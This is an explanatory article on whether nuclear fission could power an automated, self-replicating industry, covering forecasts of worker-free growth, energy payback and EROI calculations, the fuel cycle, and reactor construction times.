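# Nuclear fission as a power source for autonomously growing industry

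## What an automated industry needs from its power supply, and how fission supplies it

Nuclear fission is the splitting of heavy atoms, in practice almost always uranium. It releases heat, which power plants use to generate about 9 per cent of the world's electricity. People build and run those plants and make their fuel. A newer question is whether fission could power an industry without people, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, as well as the power plants to run them. Fission's advantages are that uranium holds a great deal of energy in little mass and that reactors run day and night. However, an industry that copies itself would also have to copy the long chain of specialised facilities between a uranium mine and a running reactor.

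### Industry that copies itself

An autonomously growing industry is a productive system that maintains and expands itself without human labour, physical or mental. It would include mines, smelters, factories, robots, computers and power plants. If its capacity grows at a constant continuous rate *g*, its doubling time is ln 2 divided by *g*, so an industry growing at 0.69 a year doubles every year.

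Such an industry can grow alone only if it makes everything it needs to copy itself. The degree to which it does so is its closure, which can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by mass or by kinds of part. Suppose a factory weighs 1,000 tonnes and contains 10,000 kinds of part. It makes its own frames, pipes, cables and motors, which account for 990 tonnes but only 6,000 kinds. The other 4,000 kinds, such as chips, sensors and precision bearings, weigh 10 tonnes together. Closure is then 99 per cent by mass and 60 per cent by kind. The last 10 tonnes are imported parts, which must come from outside or from a stock. A stock of 100 tonnes would be enough for ten copies, so growth would stop at eleven factories, after about three and a half doublings, or sooner if repairs also drew on the stock.

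The idea of closure comes from space engineering. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described a factory for the Moon that would start as a 100-ton "seed" and make its own mass in new machinery each year. They reported earlier estimates that manufacturing in space could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure, with light, hard-to-make items such as microelectronics and ball bearings still coming from Earth. Those estimates concerned factories that did not copy themselves, so they are at best a loose guide. The three tests that Freitas and Zachary set for any design are more useful here: whether the system can make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. They argued that Earth's industry as a whole passes the first test, since its machines all come from other machines within it. They added that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

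### Forecasts of growth without workers

Interest in the subject has revived with forecasts of what AI could do once it can direct robots. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot factories able to build more robot factories might at first double in about a year, using today's physical technology. Their first estimate starts from US manufacturing, which each year produces roughly half the value of its buildings and equipment. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which they shorten to a year or less because capable AI would run the same equipment better. Their second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to a year or two to account for building new factories, then shorten it to about one year to account for savings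 on human mental work.

Davidson and Hadshar present this as a rough research note, and in one appendix they settle on "a few years" instead. The larger gap for this question is electricity, because their first route uses figures for manufacturing alone, and national accounts count power stations and mines in other sectors. The estimate therefore assumes that the power supply keeps up with manufacturing.

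Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoids that gap by using US input-output tables, which record what every industry, including power plants, buys from every other. Binder also finds a doubling time of roughly one year, or closer to two for an economy that replaces fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. In one sentence of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, a long study of solar power, Binder rules out fission as a route to the fastest growth because large plants take so long to build. That leaves open whether fission could sustain slower growth.

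Estimates of how soon any industry could do without people differ widely. In January 2026 Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed that forecasters watch for a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems, together with the chips, robots and power plants behind them, that could go on making copies of themselves if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks this more likely than not within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

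Much of their disagreement is about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects the limit is software more than hardware, and expects general-purpose robots to improve quickly as AI does. Lee says that robot hands lack a human sense of touch and that machines break down after days of use. Lee also stresses that the last 1 per cent of each job keeps a person at every mine and along every cable, even when machines do the rest. Another obstacle is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every semiconductor worker vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that AI systems will either have learned those jobs already, because automating them is profitable, or will work them out by reading and trial and error.

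Lee's argument applies readily to nuclear plants and fuel works, which also depend on specialists. Cotra's reply applies less well, because mistakes made while learning to run a reactor can do serious damage. Power supply also matters to Cotra's own case. The January essay describes a world where people still build and maintain the power plants, and AI systems left alone might struggle to make the necessary robots before the grid failed. In the debate, Cotra asks for a survey of how far each step of power production is already automated, and guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

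### What growth requires of a power source

If an industry doubles every year, its electricity supply must roughly double too. A supply that starts at 1 GWe (a gigawatt of electrical output, about one large reactor) would exceed the capacity of all the world's present reactors before the end of the ninth year. Whether a power source can grow this fast depends on several properties.

One limit on growth is the energy needed to build a power plant, including its steel, concrete and machinery. A new plant adds nothing to growth until it has generated that much energy. The time this takes, called the energy payback time, caps the growth rate however cheap everything else becomes.

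Build time matters separately. If a plant takes five years to build and industry doubles every year, industry will be 32 times its initial size when the plant opens. To keep pace, builders would need 31 plants under construction for every one in operation, tying up material that produces nothing until the plants are finished. If industry doubled every ten years, the same build time would cause little trouble, because fewer than one plant would be under construction for every two in operation.

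The industry must also be able to make the parts for its power plants. Being able to make every kind of part matters more than being able to make most of a plant's mass, because a plant that lacks one valve or one set of instruments may be unable to start. Mines and fuel works have to double along with the power plants. Each new reactor also needs a full load of fuel, called its first core, before it can start, and this load is larger than the yearly reload that follows.

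The last requirement is steady power. In Forethought's robot calculation, machines produce three times as much as human workers solely because they work day and night. If their power source stopped every evening, the industry would lose much of that gain unless it also built storage.

### How a fission plant works

A reactor runs on a chain reaction. When a neutron strikes an atom of uranium-235, the atom usually splits into two lighter ones, giving off heat and two or three more neutrons. If exactly one of those neutrons, on average, splits another atom, the reaction continues at a constant rate. The others escape or end up in surrounding material. Operators adjust the reaction rate with control rods, which contain neutron absorbers such as boron or silver. Pushing the rods fully in stops the chain reaction.

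A circulating fluid carries the heat away from the core. More than 90 per cent of the world's reactors are water-based, according to *Nuclear Essentials*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international trade body. In most of these, the water also slows the neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. In the most common type, the pressurised water reactor, high pressure keeps the water from boiling as it passes through the core. This water then passes its heat through metal tubes to a second circuit, where water boils into steam. In a boiling water reactor, the steam forms in the core itself.

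Either way, the steam drives a turbine that turns a generator, and a condenser cools the steam back to water for reuse. Only about a third of the heat becomes electricity, so a plant that generates 1 GW of electricity must shed about 2 GW of heat into a river, the sea or the air, which limits where builders can put it. Cooling must also continue after shutdown, because the fragments of split atoms keep decaying and giving off heat.

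The machinery that turns steam into electricity in a nuclear plant resembles that of a coal-fired plant. An industry able to build turbines, condensers and generators for coal would therefore already make many of the parts that a nuclear plant needs. It would also need the reactor vessel, the control and safety equipment, and the fuel.

### From ore to spent fuel

*The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes how reactor fuel passes through several separate facilities. A mine extracts ore, of which uranium is usually a small fraction. A mill processes the ore into a uranium concentrate called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride gas. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 from the natural 0.7 per cent to the 3 to 5 per cent that most reactors use. A fabrication plant makes the enriched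 uranium into ceramic pellets, puts them in metal rods and bundles the rods into fuel assemblies. The assemblies then spend about three years in the reactor, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*. Operators cool the spent fuel in a pool of water, after which it may go to disposal or to reprocessing, which recovers material for new fuel.

All this work yields a highly concentrated fuel. The World Nuclear Association's *Heat Values of Various Fuels* assumes that each tonne of uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent gives 45,000 megawatt-days of heat before operators remove it. A megawatt-day is 86,400 megajoules, so the tonne yields about 3.9 million gigajoules, roughly 156,000 times the 25 or so gigajoules from a tonne of good hard coal. A 1 GWe reactor running at the average rate for the world's fleet would use about 20 tonnes of this fuel a year, while a coal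 plant of the same output and efficiency would burn 3.2 million tonnes of coal.

The comparison somewhat overstates uranium's advantage, because enrichment leaves most of the original metal behind. By the same association's figures, a kilogram of natural uranium yields 500 gigajoules in an ordinary reactor, so each kilogram of fuel takes nearly 8 kilograms of natural uranium, and the advantage over coal falls to 20,000 to one. The European Nuclear Society's *Fuel comparison* puts it at 14,000 to one. Both sources give about 45,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of uranium, but the society's figures imply coal with more energy per kilogram and a plant that turns 40 per cent of its heat into electricity. At either ratio, an industry that handles millions of tonnes of steel and concrete could easily move and store the fuel.

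Twenty tonnes of fuel a year is a tiny share of the mass a large industry uses, but making it requires mining, milling, conversion, enrichment and fabrication, each with its own equipment. An industry could therefore produce more than 99.9 per cent of what it needs by mass and still be unable to make its own fuel.

### The present fleet

The world had 400 GWe of operable nuclear capacity at the end of 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). Other organizations report different totals, mainly because they treat long-idle reactors differently. Nuclear reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025.

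Reactors that reported generating electricity during the year had an average capacity factor, which is actual output divided by output at continuous full power, of 83.7 per cent. This figure is the better measure of how steadily a working reactor runs. Dividing the whole fleet's output by its whole capacity gives about 77 per cent, which better measures what the installed fleet delivers. Both figures come from plants with human crews, so they show what the machinery can do under skilled care but not how it would perform without people.

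Nuclear capacity grew only slightly during 2025, from 398 to 400 GWe, as three reactors joined the grid and seven shut down. At that rate, the fleet would take nearly 140 years to double. Demand and politics explain part of the slow growth (the association attributes four of the seven closures to political decisions), so it doesn't show how fast an automated industry could build reactors.

The World Nuclear Association found no general decline in capacity factor as reactors age, and 46 operable reactors started operating more than fifty years ago. Such long service is one of nuclear power's best features for an ordinary utility. An industry that doubled every year would gain little from it, because after ten years the original plants would supply less than a thousandth of its electricity. Binder's solar design for rapid growth therefore allows each panel a working life of one year.

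## How fast nuclear power could repay the energy spent on its own growth

An industry that runs on fission must get the energy to build new reactors from the ones it has already finished. If it starts too many at once, building them will take more energy than the running ones deliver. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Energy Return on Investment*, many studies in the 1970s seem to have assumed that a rapid nuclear expansion would cause a temporary energy deficit. How fast a fleet can grow without a deficit depends mainly on the energy payback time and the construction time.

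### The limit that energy sets on growth

A plant's payback time, *T*, is the number of years it takes to generate the energy spent on building it. A plant with an average output of 1 GW therefore takes *T* gigawatt-years to build. We assume for now that a plant opens as soon as its builders have spent this energy. A fleet with an average output of *K* gigawatts that devotes everything to new plants can then add *K*/*T* gigawatts a year, so its growth rate cannot exceed 1/*T* per year.

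Real plants absorb energy for years before they open. Suppose that builders spend the energy evenly over a construction time *B*, so that each gigawatt under construction draws *T*/*B* gigawatts. A fleet growing steadily at rate *g* will reach *K* × exp(*gB*) after *B* years, where exp is the exponential function. Every plant due to open within that time is already under construction. The capacity under construction is therefore *K* × (exp(*gB*) − 1), and the power it draws is

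(*T*/*B*) × *K* × (exp(*gB*) − 1).

The fleet can supply at most *K*. Setting the two equal gives exp(*gB*) − 1 = *B*/*T*, and taking logarithms gives the fastest possible growth rate:

*g* = ln(1 + *B*/*T*) / *B*.

When *B* is very short, this reduces to 1/*T* again.

*Total Energy Investment in Nuclear Power Plants* (Rombough and Koen, 1975) estimates that building a 1,000 MWe water-cooled plant takes about 4.1 billion kilowatt-hours. Running at 80 per cent of capacity, the plant generates 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so *T*, the time it takes to repay the energy spent on its construction, is a little under 0.6 years. If construction took no time, a fleet of such plants could double every five months. The doubling time rises to 0.7 years if each plant takes one year to build, 1.6 years if it takes 62 months, and 3.0 years if it takes 163 months, as in a badly delayed build.

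A nuclear fleet can double slightly more than three times in the 62 months it takes to build one plant, because a running plant generates 8.6 times its own construction energy in that time. It can therefore supply the energy to build 8.6 new plants at once, and when those open, the fleet is 9.6 times its earlier size. Over a 163-month build, each running plant can support almost 23 others, so making the build nearly fourteen times longer, from one year to 163 months, lengthens the doubling time only about fourfold. If the payback time were five years, each running plant could support just one other during a 62-month build, and the fleet would need five years to double.

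The doubling time also depends on when the energy is spent. If builders had to spend it all on the first day of a 62-month build, doubling would take 2.2 years instead of 1.6. A common shortcut treats all the energy as spent halfway through construction, which gives a slightly low estimate of 1.4 years.

### What the limit leaves out

The formula leaves out the energy used to produce fuel. Rombough and Koen estimated this at 340 to 360 million kilowatt-hours a year, about 5 per cent of the plant's output. With that deducted, the doubling time for a 62-month build is still 1.6 years. Wear matters even less in a fast-growing fleet, because almost all the plants are new.

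The more serious omission is the energy needed to build other capital, including the forges, cranes, robots and factories that make reactors. The industry would presumably also use energy for purposes other than building power plants. If only half the fleet's output goes into building plants, the effective payback time doubles, and a fleet with 62-month builds doubles every 2.1 years. If only a quarter does, doubling takes 3.1 years. The formula also leaves out whether there are enough crews and forges for 8.6 construction sites per running plant.

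Slower growth greatly reduces the share of output a fleet must spend on construction. If the energy payback time is 0.6 years and construction takes 62 months, a fleet that doubles every two years would spend 58 per cent of its output on construction, while one that doubles every five years would spend 12 per cent.

### How much energy a plant takes to build

A recent estimate agrees closely with the one from 1975. *Techno-Economic Boundary Analysis of Small Modular Reactor Cogeneration for Hyperscale Data Center* (2026) uses a figure equivalent to 4.5 megawatt-hours of electricity per kilowatt of capacity, or 4.5 billion kilowatt-hours for a 1,000 MWe plant. The figure covers construction and decommissioning but not fuel, and implies a payback time of 0.57 years at a capacity factor of 90 per cent. It is a midpoint for water-cooled reactors taken from earlier work by Lenzen, not a new count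 of what goes into a plant, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

Studies that do count materials give much lower figures. In *Energy intensities, EROIs, and energy payback times of electricity generating power plants*, Weißbach, Ruprecht and colleagues (2013) estimate that building a 1,340 MW plant takes 4,050 terajoules. That is 0.84 billion kilowatt-hours per 1,000 MW, a fifth of the 1975 figure. They give a payback time of about two months, even though they include decommissioning and deduct the energy for fuel and maintenance from the plant's output.

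The World Nuclear Association adopts their construction figure, adds the energy to enrich the first core, and gets a repayment time of about six weeks. It also makes a rough check from quantities of material. An older pressurised water reactor contains about 36 tonnes of steel and 75 cubic metres of concrete per megawatt, which comes to 2.3 petajoules per gigawatt. The EPR, a larger European design, comes to 3.0. The association is an industry body with an interest in low figures, but the figures it lists run from 2 petajoules for a 1,200 MW Swedish reactor to 24 petajoules for a 1,000 MW plant in a 1977 study. The figure of 4.1 billion kilowatt-hours, or 14.8 petajoules, falls in the middle.

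Part of the gap probably comes from work that a list of materials leaves out. Pearce (2008), in *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology*, points out that such lists omit instruments and controls, as well as the extra energy needed to make complicated, high-specification components in small numbers. These parts would also be the hardest for an automated industry to make. The association, however, estimates that materials account for 95 per cent of construction energy. Until someone measures an actual project's energy use in detail, 0.6 years is the more cautious figure to plan with.

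### Why estimates of nuclear's energy return disagree

Most of the argument in the literature is about a related quantity, the energy return on investment (EROI), which is the energy a plant delivers over its life divided by the energy spent building, fuelling, maintaining and dismantling it. Weißbach and colleagues give nuclear power an EROI of 75, the highest of any source they studied. Tyner, Costanza and Fowler (1988), in *The Net-Energy Yield of Nuclear Power*, concluded that a large nuclear programme might deliver no net energy.

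Tyner and his co-authors asked whether a nuclear system could replicate itself, make up for the energy it used and leave enough for everything else, which is very close to the question an automated industry faces. They used money as a stand-in for energy, multiplying each dollar of cost by the average energy the US economy used per dollar of output. They included wages, interest, profits and taxes, on the grounds that the people who receive them spend them on goods that take energy to make.

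This greatly raises the estimated energy input. Tyner and colleagues' worked example is a 1,000 MW plant that costs $2,000 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars. At their middle ratio of energy to money, that price alone represents 12.6 billion kilowatt-hours, three times the figure from Rombough and Koen. An annual charge of 10.28 per cent for interest, profit, tax and insurance, paid for thirty years, roughly triples it. They also added the cost of transmission lines, and assumed that the system would run at only 40 to 60 per cent of capacity because some plants would have to stand in reserve. They imagined builders starting one plant a month for a hundred years, with 360 running at any time once the programme matured. The average net yield was about a twentieth of US energy use at the time on their most optimistic assumptions, and negligible or negative on the others.

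Weißbach and colleagues reject cost-based estimates of this kind because so much of the money spent on nuclear power goes to licensing and administration. Their objection is reasonable for an industry without people, where nobody would draw wages or spend profits, and interest and taxes are only transfers of money between people. But counting only the plant's own materials leaves out the energy needed to build and run the robots and computers that replaced the workers. The right figure for an automated industry should lie between the results of the two methods.

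Enrichment accounts for another large part of the spread. Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units (SWU). Pearce gives 2,400 to 3,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU for gaseous diffusion, the older method, and 40 to 100 for gas centrifuges. The World Nuclear Association assumes that a 1,000 MWe reactor needs about 115,000 SWU for each yearly reload. Diffusion would therefore use about 4 per cent of the plant's electricity, which is most of what Rombough and Koen allowed for the whole fuel cycle, while centrifuges would use less than 0.1 per cent. The first core needs some 200,000 SWU, which would take three or four weeks of the plant's output with diffusion and about half a day's with centrifuges.

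The association says that switching from diffusion to centrifuges tripled nuclear power's overall energy return. Weißbach and colleagues assume a mixture of the two methods in their main estimate, an EROI of 75, which rises to 105 if all enrichment uses centrifuges. Even so, *Re-examining the Role of Nuclear Fusion in a Renewables-Based Energy Mix* (2021) attributes about half the life-cycle energy input of a pressurised water reactor to its fuel cycle. Because that energy is spread over decades, it is equivalent to only a small part of each year's output.

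Some of the disagreement is only about accounting. One analysis of the Forsmark plant in Sweden gave an EROI of 93 because it subtracted the electricity for enrichment from the plant's output. Weißbach and colleagues counted that electricity as an input instead, which lowered the EROI to 53. Assuming a plant life of sixty years instead of forty then raised it to 80. Neither change affects growth, because the surplus available for building new plants is the same however enrichment is counted, and a longer life does not help a plant return the energy spent on its construction any sooner. Likewise, the energy needed for waste disposal and dismantling lowers the EROI, but it is spent long after a fast-growing fleet has multiplied.

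Researchers also disagree about how to add heat and electricity together. Weißbach and colleagues count a unit of each as equal. Raugei, Carbajales-Dale and colleagues (2015), in *Rebuttal*, compare this to mixing apples and oranges. They defend the standard definition of payback time, which is the time a plant takes to generate as much electricity as the existing grid would have made from the primary energy (energy as found in nature) invested in the plant. If the grid turns a third of its primary energy into electricity, each unit of the plant's output counts as three units of primary energy.

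That definition suits someone deciding what to add to today's grid. An industry powered only by its own reactors would have no other grid to compare them with. Its payback time would depend on how much electricity the plants deliver and how much it would take to make their parts, including the steel and cement that manufacturers now make with fuel. Nobody in this dispute calculates the second figure. If electric processes needed less energy than the furnaces they replaced, payback would be faster than estimates based on today's inputs.

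### Could growth consume all of nuclear's output?

Pearce applied the 1/*T* limit to climate policy and calculated that replacing fossil fuels and meeting new demand with nuclear power would require the fleet to grow from 349 GW to about 18,850 GW by 2050, or 10.5 per cent a year for forty years. With a payback time of ten years, the fleet could grow by at most 10 per cent a year, even if it put all its output into new plants. Pearce calls this effect "cannibalistic" because building new reactors uses the energy from existing ones.

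The algebra is sound, and with no delay it gives the same limit as the formula above. The ten-year payback time is much harder to defend. For ore containing 0.1 per cent uranium, Pearce took ranges of 1.5 to 12 years for Europe and 5.5 to 92 years for the United States from a 1985 publication by Storm van Leeuwen, a critic of nuclear power. Later estimates by Storm van Leeuwen and a co-author have matched measurements poorly. The World Nuclear Association reports that their method implies an energy use of 69 petajoules a year for the Rössing uranium mine in Namibia, whereas the mine reported about 1 petajoule and the whole country used about 50. This comparison does not directly test the 1985 figures, but it is a good reason not to rely on them.

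Pearce's definition of payback also includes all the energy a plant needs over its life, as if builders had to supply the energy for decades of fuel and eventual dismantling in advance. For a pressurised water reactor, using the inputs from Rombough and Koen, this definition gives a payback time of 2.1 years, compared with 0.6 for construction alone. But the energy for each year's fuel can come from that year's electricity. With a payback time of 0.6 years and 62-month builds, the expansion Pearce describes would use about 8 per cent of the fleet's output for construction, plus the energy needed for its fuel.

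The table below gives the shortest possible doubling time in years for three payback times, calculated from the growth formula with all output going into new plants.

| Energy payback time | No delay | 1-year build | 62-month build | 163-month build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (World Nuclear Association) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 years (Rombough and Koen) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 years (Pearce's example) | 6.9 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 11.0 |

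The fivefold disagreement between the first two rows has little effect once builds take five years or more, because construction time is then the main constraint. Better energy accounting or more efficient steelworks would save only months. If payback took ten years, energy would be the main constraint instead, and faster building would help little. The evidence from materials, enrichment and mining supports the upper rows.

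### Counting the rest of the economy

Binder's input-output model, from the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), includes what a calculation based on energy alone leaves out. It divides the US economy into 398 sectors and adds two more for robots and data centres. For each sector, it accounts for purchases from the other sectors, the equipment and buildings needed, and how fast these wear out.

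A version with just one sector shows the principle. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and power and 5 cents of worn-out equipment, and requires 90 cents of capital. The remaining 45 cents can buy new capital, so the economy can grow by 45/90, or 0.5 a year. With 400 sectors, the same condition becomes a matrix equation:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gCx*.

Here *x* lists the output of every sector, *A* the inputs the sectors use up, *D* the replacements for wear, and *C* the capital they need. A standard theorem guarantees that one growth rate satisfies this equation with every sector's output positive. It is the maximum growth rate, and the corresponding *x* is the mix of industries that achieves it. That mix contains far more construction, machinery and metal production than today's economy.

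Binder's fossil-fuelled baseline grows at 0.79 a year, doubling in about eleven months. Binder assumes that factories run around the clock except for realistic maintenance stops, that a robot body costs $30,000, and that all output goes back into growth. This growth cannot last, because Binder estimates that the world's remaining oil would support only about one doubling of the capital stock.

Binder therefore also models economies that run entirely on electricity. Binder assumes that electricity replaces the direct use of fossil fuels with a third as much energy, because electric motors are more efficient. This raises total electricity demand by 42 per cent. For each kind of power plant, Binder breaks down the projected cost into products such as steel, electronics and construction, and assumes that plants of that kind supply the whole grid. The resulting yearly growth rates depend on which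 year's projected costs the model uses.

| Power source | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Solar with 4-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

At 2030 costs, the modelled economy doubles every 1.4 years with nuclear power and every 1.5 years with solar and batteries. This difference is too small to be meaningful. When Binder ran a coarser version of the model, with 45 sectors and different capital data, the growth rate for the present US economy was 0.54 instead of 0.61. The choice of data therefore affects the result more than the choice between these two power sources. The two grids also do not provide the same service, because four hours of storage would leave much of the night without power.

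Even so, the nuclear result is useful because growth is much slower than the energy limit alone would allow. With an energy payback time of 0.6 years and no delay, the economy could grow at a rate of 1.7 per year. In Binder's model, the nuclear economy grows at less than a third of that rate because it must also reproduce its steel mills, machine shops, robots and everything else.

### What happens when construction takes time

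Binder mentions neither build delay nor nuclear fuel in describing how the electrified economies work. The results clearly leave out the delay, because they are presented alongside a fossil baseline of 0.79, the model's figure for an economy where every building and machine is ready at once. The underlying cost data account for waiting, but only at ordinary interest rates, which are tiny compared with growth of 50 per cent a year. Binder also describes removing coal, oil and gas from the model but never mentions adding uranium mines, enrichment or fuel fabrication. The figure of 0.50 should therefore be read as an upper limit that assumes instant reactors and probably ignores the work of supplying fuel. Omitting the delay is a significant flaw, though omitting the fuel matters little if centrifuges do the enrichment.

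Binder tests the effect of delay on the fossil-fuelled economy, using a construction lag of about half the build time. If machinery arrives instantly but every structure has a lag of three months, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.73. It falls to 0.68 with a lag of six months, 0.60 with one year and 0.49 with two. A two-year lag corresponds to a build of about four years, which is quick for a large reactor. These figures do not carry over directly to a nuclear economy, because they are based on the same lag for every structure, whereas a reactor might take five years to build and a factory six months.

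A rough calculation can estimate how much reactor construction time slows growth. At a growth rate of 0.50 a year, the nuclear economy takes two years to reproduce its capital. The fossil-fuelled one, at 0.79, takes 1.27 years. If the difference of 0.73 years represents reactors that take 62 months to build, and everything else is built instantly, growth falls to about 0.32 a year and doubling takes 2.2 years. If all the economy's capital takes 62 months to build, the formula with *T* = 2 gives a doubling time of 2.8 years. The doubling time for a nuclear economy with quickly built factories and five-year reactors probably lies between these two figures. For reactors that take 163 months, the same method gives 3.5 to 4.6 years.

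Construction time also removes nuclear's small lead over solar with batteries. By the same calculation, if reactors took only about a year to build and solar farms took almost no time to install, the nuclear economy's rate would fall to the solar economy's 0.45.

Binder's later study of solar power accepts that nuclear power could in principle supply a much larger economy, and that at the physical limits a nuclear plant might repay its energy in days or weeks, much like solar or fossil fuels. But it still rules out fission because of construction time. This appears at first to conflict with the earlier result, in which nuclear grew slightly faster than solar with batteries.

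The two studies are consistent once the calculation includes construction time and the growth target is clear. The later study looks for a power supply that could double within weeks, using very light solar panels. Even if a reactor repaid its construction energy in one week, a fleet of them could not double in less than about eight months if each took 62 months to build. With a one-year build, doubling would still take nine weeks. Fission is therefore a poor candidate for the growth that Binder has in mind, and no plausible gain in energy efficiency would change that. An industry that only needed to double every two or three years could still use fission if it could finish its reactors in about five years and had enough factories to build several for every one in operation.

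## How long a reactor takes to build, and why

An industry running on fission could double every two or three years only if it built each reactor in about five years. A few builders manage that now, and Japanese companies were faster in the 1990s, but many recent projects have taken ten years or more. How much automation could shorten construction depends on which steps take up the time.

### The record for large reactors

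The 62-month and 163-month builds in the growth calculations above are Zhangzhou 2 in China and Rajasthan 7 in India, the fastest and slowest of the three reactors that the World Nuclear Association lists as joining the grid in 2025. Mycle Schneider Consulting's *The World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025* (2025) counts four new reactors that year, but either number is too small to show how long a build typically takes. Reactors completed between 2014 and 2023 took ten years on average.

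Most reactors that have been under construction for more than ten years had work suspended for part of that time. The World Nuclear Association names only one exception, a prototype in India.

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7, two Japanese boiling water reactors from the 1990s, are among the fastest builds on record. Engineers from Toshiba, Hitachi and two building contractors report in *Development of Advanced Concept for Shortening Construction Period of ABWR Plant* that the work took 37 months from first concrete to fuel loading. The often-quoted figure of about 39 months fits the reactors' first connection to the grid, soon after fuel loading, but full commercial operation came 51.5 months after the inspection of the foundation. This speed was planned. *Construction of the advanced boiling water reactor in Japan*, written before the reactors entered service, gives a target of 52 months for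 the same interval.

The AP1000, a 1.1 GWe pressurised water reactor from the American company Westinghouse, allows a fairer comparison because two countries have built it from nearly the same drawings. Spangler, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected the dates in *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*. The first four Chinese units took around nine years to reach commercial operation, against plans of four and a half to five. Vogtle 3, in the US state of Georgia, took more than ten years against a plan of four. China then built Shidao Bay II-1, an enlarged version of the design, in a little over five years.

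| Reactor | Country | Measured from first concrete to | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7 | Japan | fuel loading | 37 |
| Zhangzhou 2 | China | grid connection | 62 |
| Shidao Bay II-1 | China | grid connection | 64 |
| First four Chinese AP1000s (average) | China | grid connection | 105 |
| Vogtle 3 | United States | commercial operation | 124 |
| Rajasthan 7 | India | grid connection | 163 |

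Five years is therefore realistic for China but not for Western Europe. China also finished Fuqing 4, a reactor of an older design, in under five years, according to Power Magazine. In France, work on Flamanville 3 began in 2007, with operation planned for 2013. ENR, a construction magazine, reported that the plant reached full power in a test more than seventeen years after work began.

### Work that the construction time leaves out

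Construction time is conventionally measured from the first structural concrete, a year or more after the project begins. *DOE NP2010 Construction Schedule Evaluation* (Crosbie and Kidwell, 2004), written for the US Department of Energy, reviewed past American builds. The average plant built before 1977 took 16 months of site preparation, 57 months from first concrete to fuel loading, and six more months to reach commercial operation.

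The schedules that four reactor vendors were then proposing averaged 13.5 months for site preparation and 38.5 months from first concrete to fuel loading. Part of the improvement on earlier builds came from moving work ahead of first concrete. Builders used to tie reinforcing steel in place afterward, but the new schedules had them assemble large sections of it beforehand, along with whole modules of the plant. Westinghouse's original plan for the AP1000 likewise allowed 42 months from first concrete to commercial operation, but 60 months from the order. The longer figure is the better guide to how long an industry's capital will be tied up.

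Licensing comes before construction. Westinghouse asked the US regulator to certify the AP1000 design in March 2002 and received approval in 2006, then submitted changes that the regulator approved in 2011. Builders poured the first concrete for the AP1000s at Vogtle in 2013. An automated industry that copied one design would do the engineering part of this process only once, so that work would have little effect on growth after the first few reactors.

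### From excavation to full power

To prepare the site, builders clear and level the ground, lay roads, and dig down to rock or firm soil. They then set a dense mat of reinforcing steel in the pit and pour the base slab over it. On the slab, they build the walls of the reactor building and the containment, an airtight shell of steel or concrete meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident.

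Builders used to leave temporary openings in these walls and bring large equipment in sideways, which could delay the whole schedule, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Many now leave the roof off and lower equipment in by crane. They build an AP1000 this way from hundreds of modules, including one of about 1,000 tonnes that surrounds the steam generators. A crane can also lift the roof into place nearly whole. Power Magazine's *Chinese Reactor Is Ahead of Schedule as U.S. Nuclear Projects Flounder* describes a crane placing a 340-tonne dome, 47 metres across, that workers had assembled from 153 prefabricated parts.

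Spangler and colleagues tracked when each large piece went into place at the Chinese AP1000s and at the later units, most of which are a localised version called the CAP1000. The table gives the average number of months from first concrete to each placement.

| Milestone | First four units | Later units |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary building module in place | 5 | 2 |
| Steam generator module in place | 10 | 6 |
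| Water tank module in place | 22 | 11 |
| Reactor vessel installed | 41 | 18 |
| Top of containment in place | 54 | 26 |
| Grid connection | 105 | 64 (Shidao Bay II-1 only) |

Once the heavy equipment is in place, crews weld the pipes that join the vessel, pumps and steam generators, fit thousands of valves, supports and instruments, and pull cable to the equipment. They then do a cold test, in which they fill the coolant circuit with water and raise the pressure above its working level to find leaks. In the hot test that follows, they bring the circuit up to working temperature, still without nuclear fuel, and run the plant's systems together. The owner of Flamanville 3 at one point planned seven months between the start of the cold test and the start of the hot test.

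Operators next load the fuel, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid, then raise the power in steps, testing at each level. Crosbie and Kidwell found that the period from fuel loading to commercial operation was about six months for both older American reactors and the new proposals. They did not expect new construction methods to shorten it.

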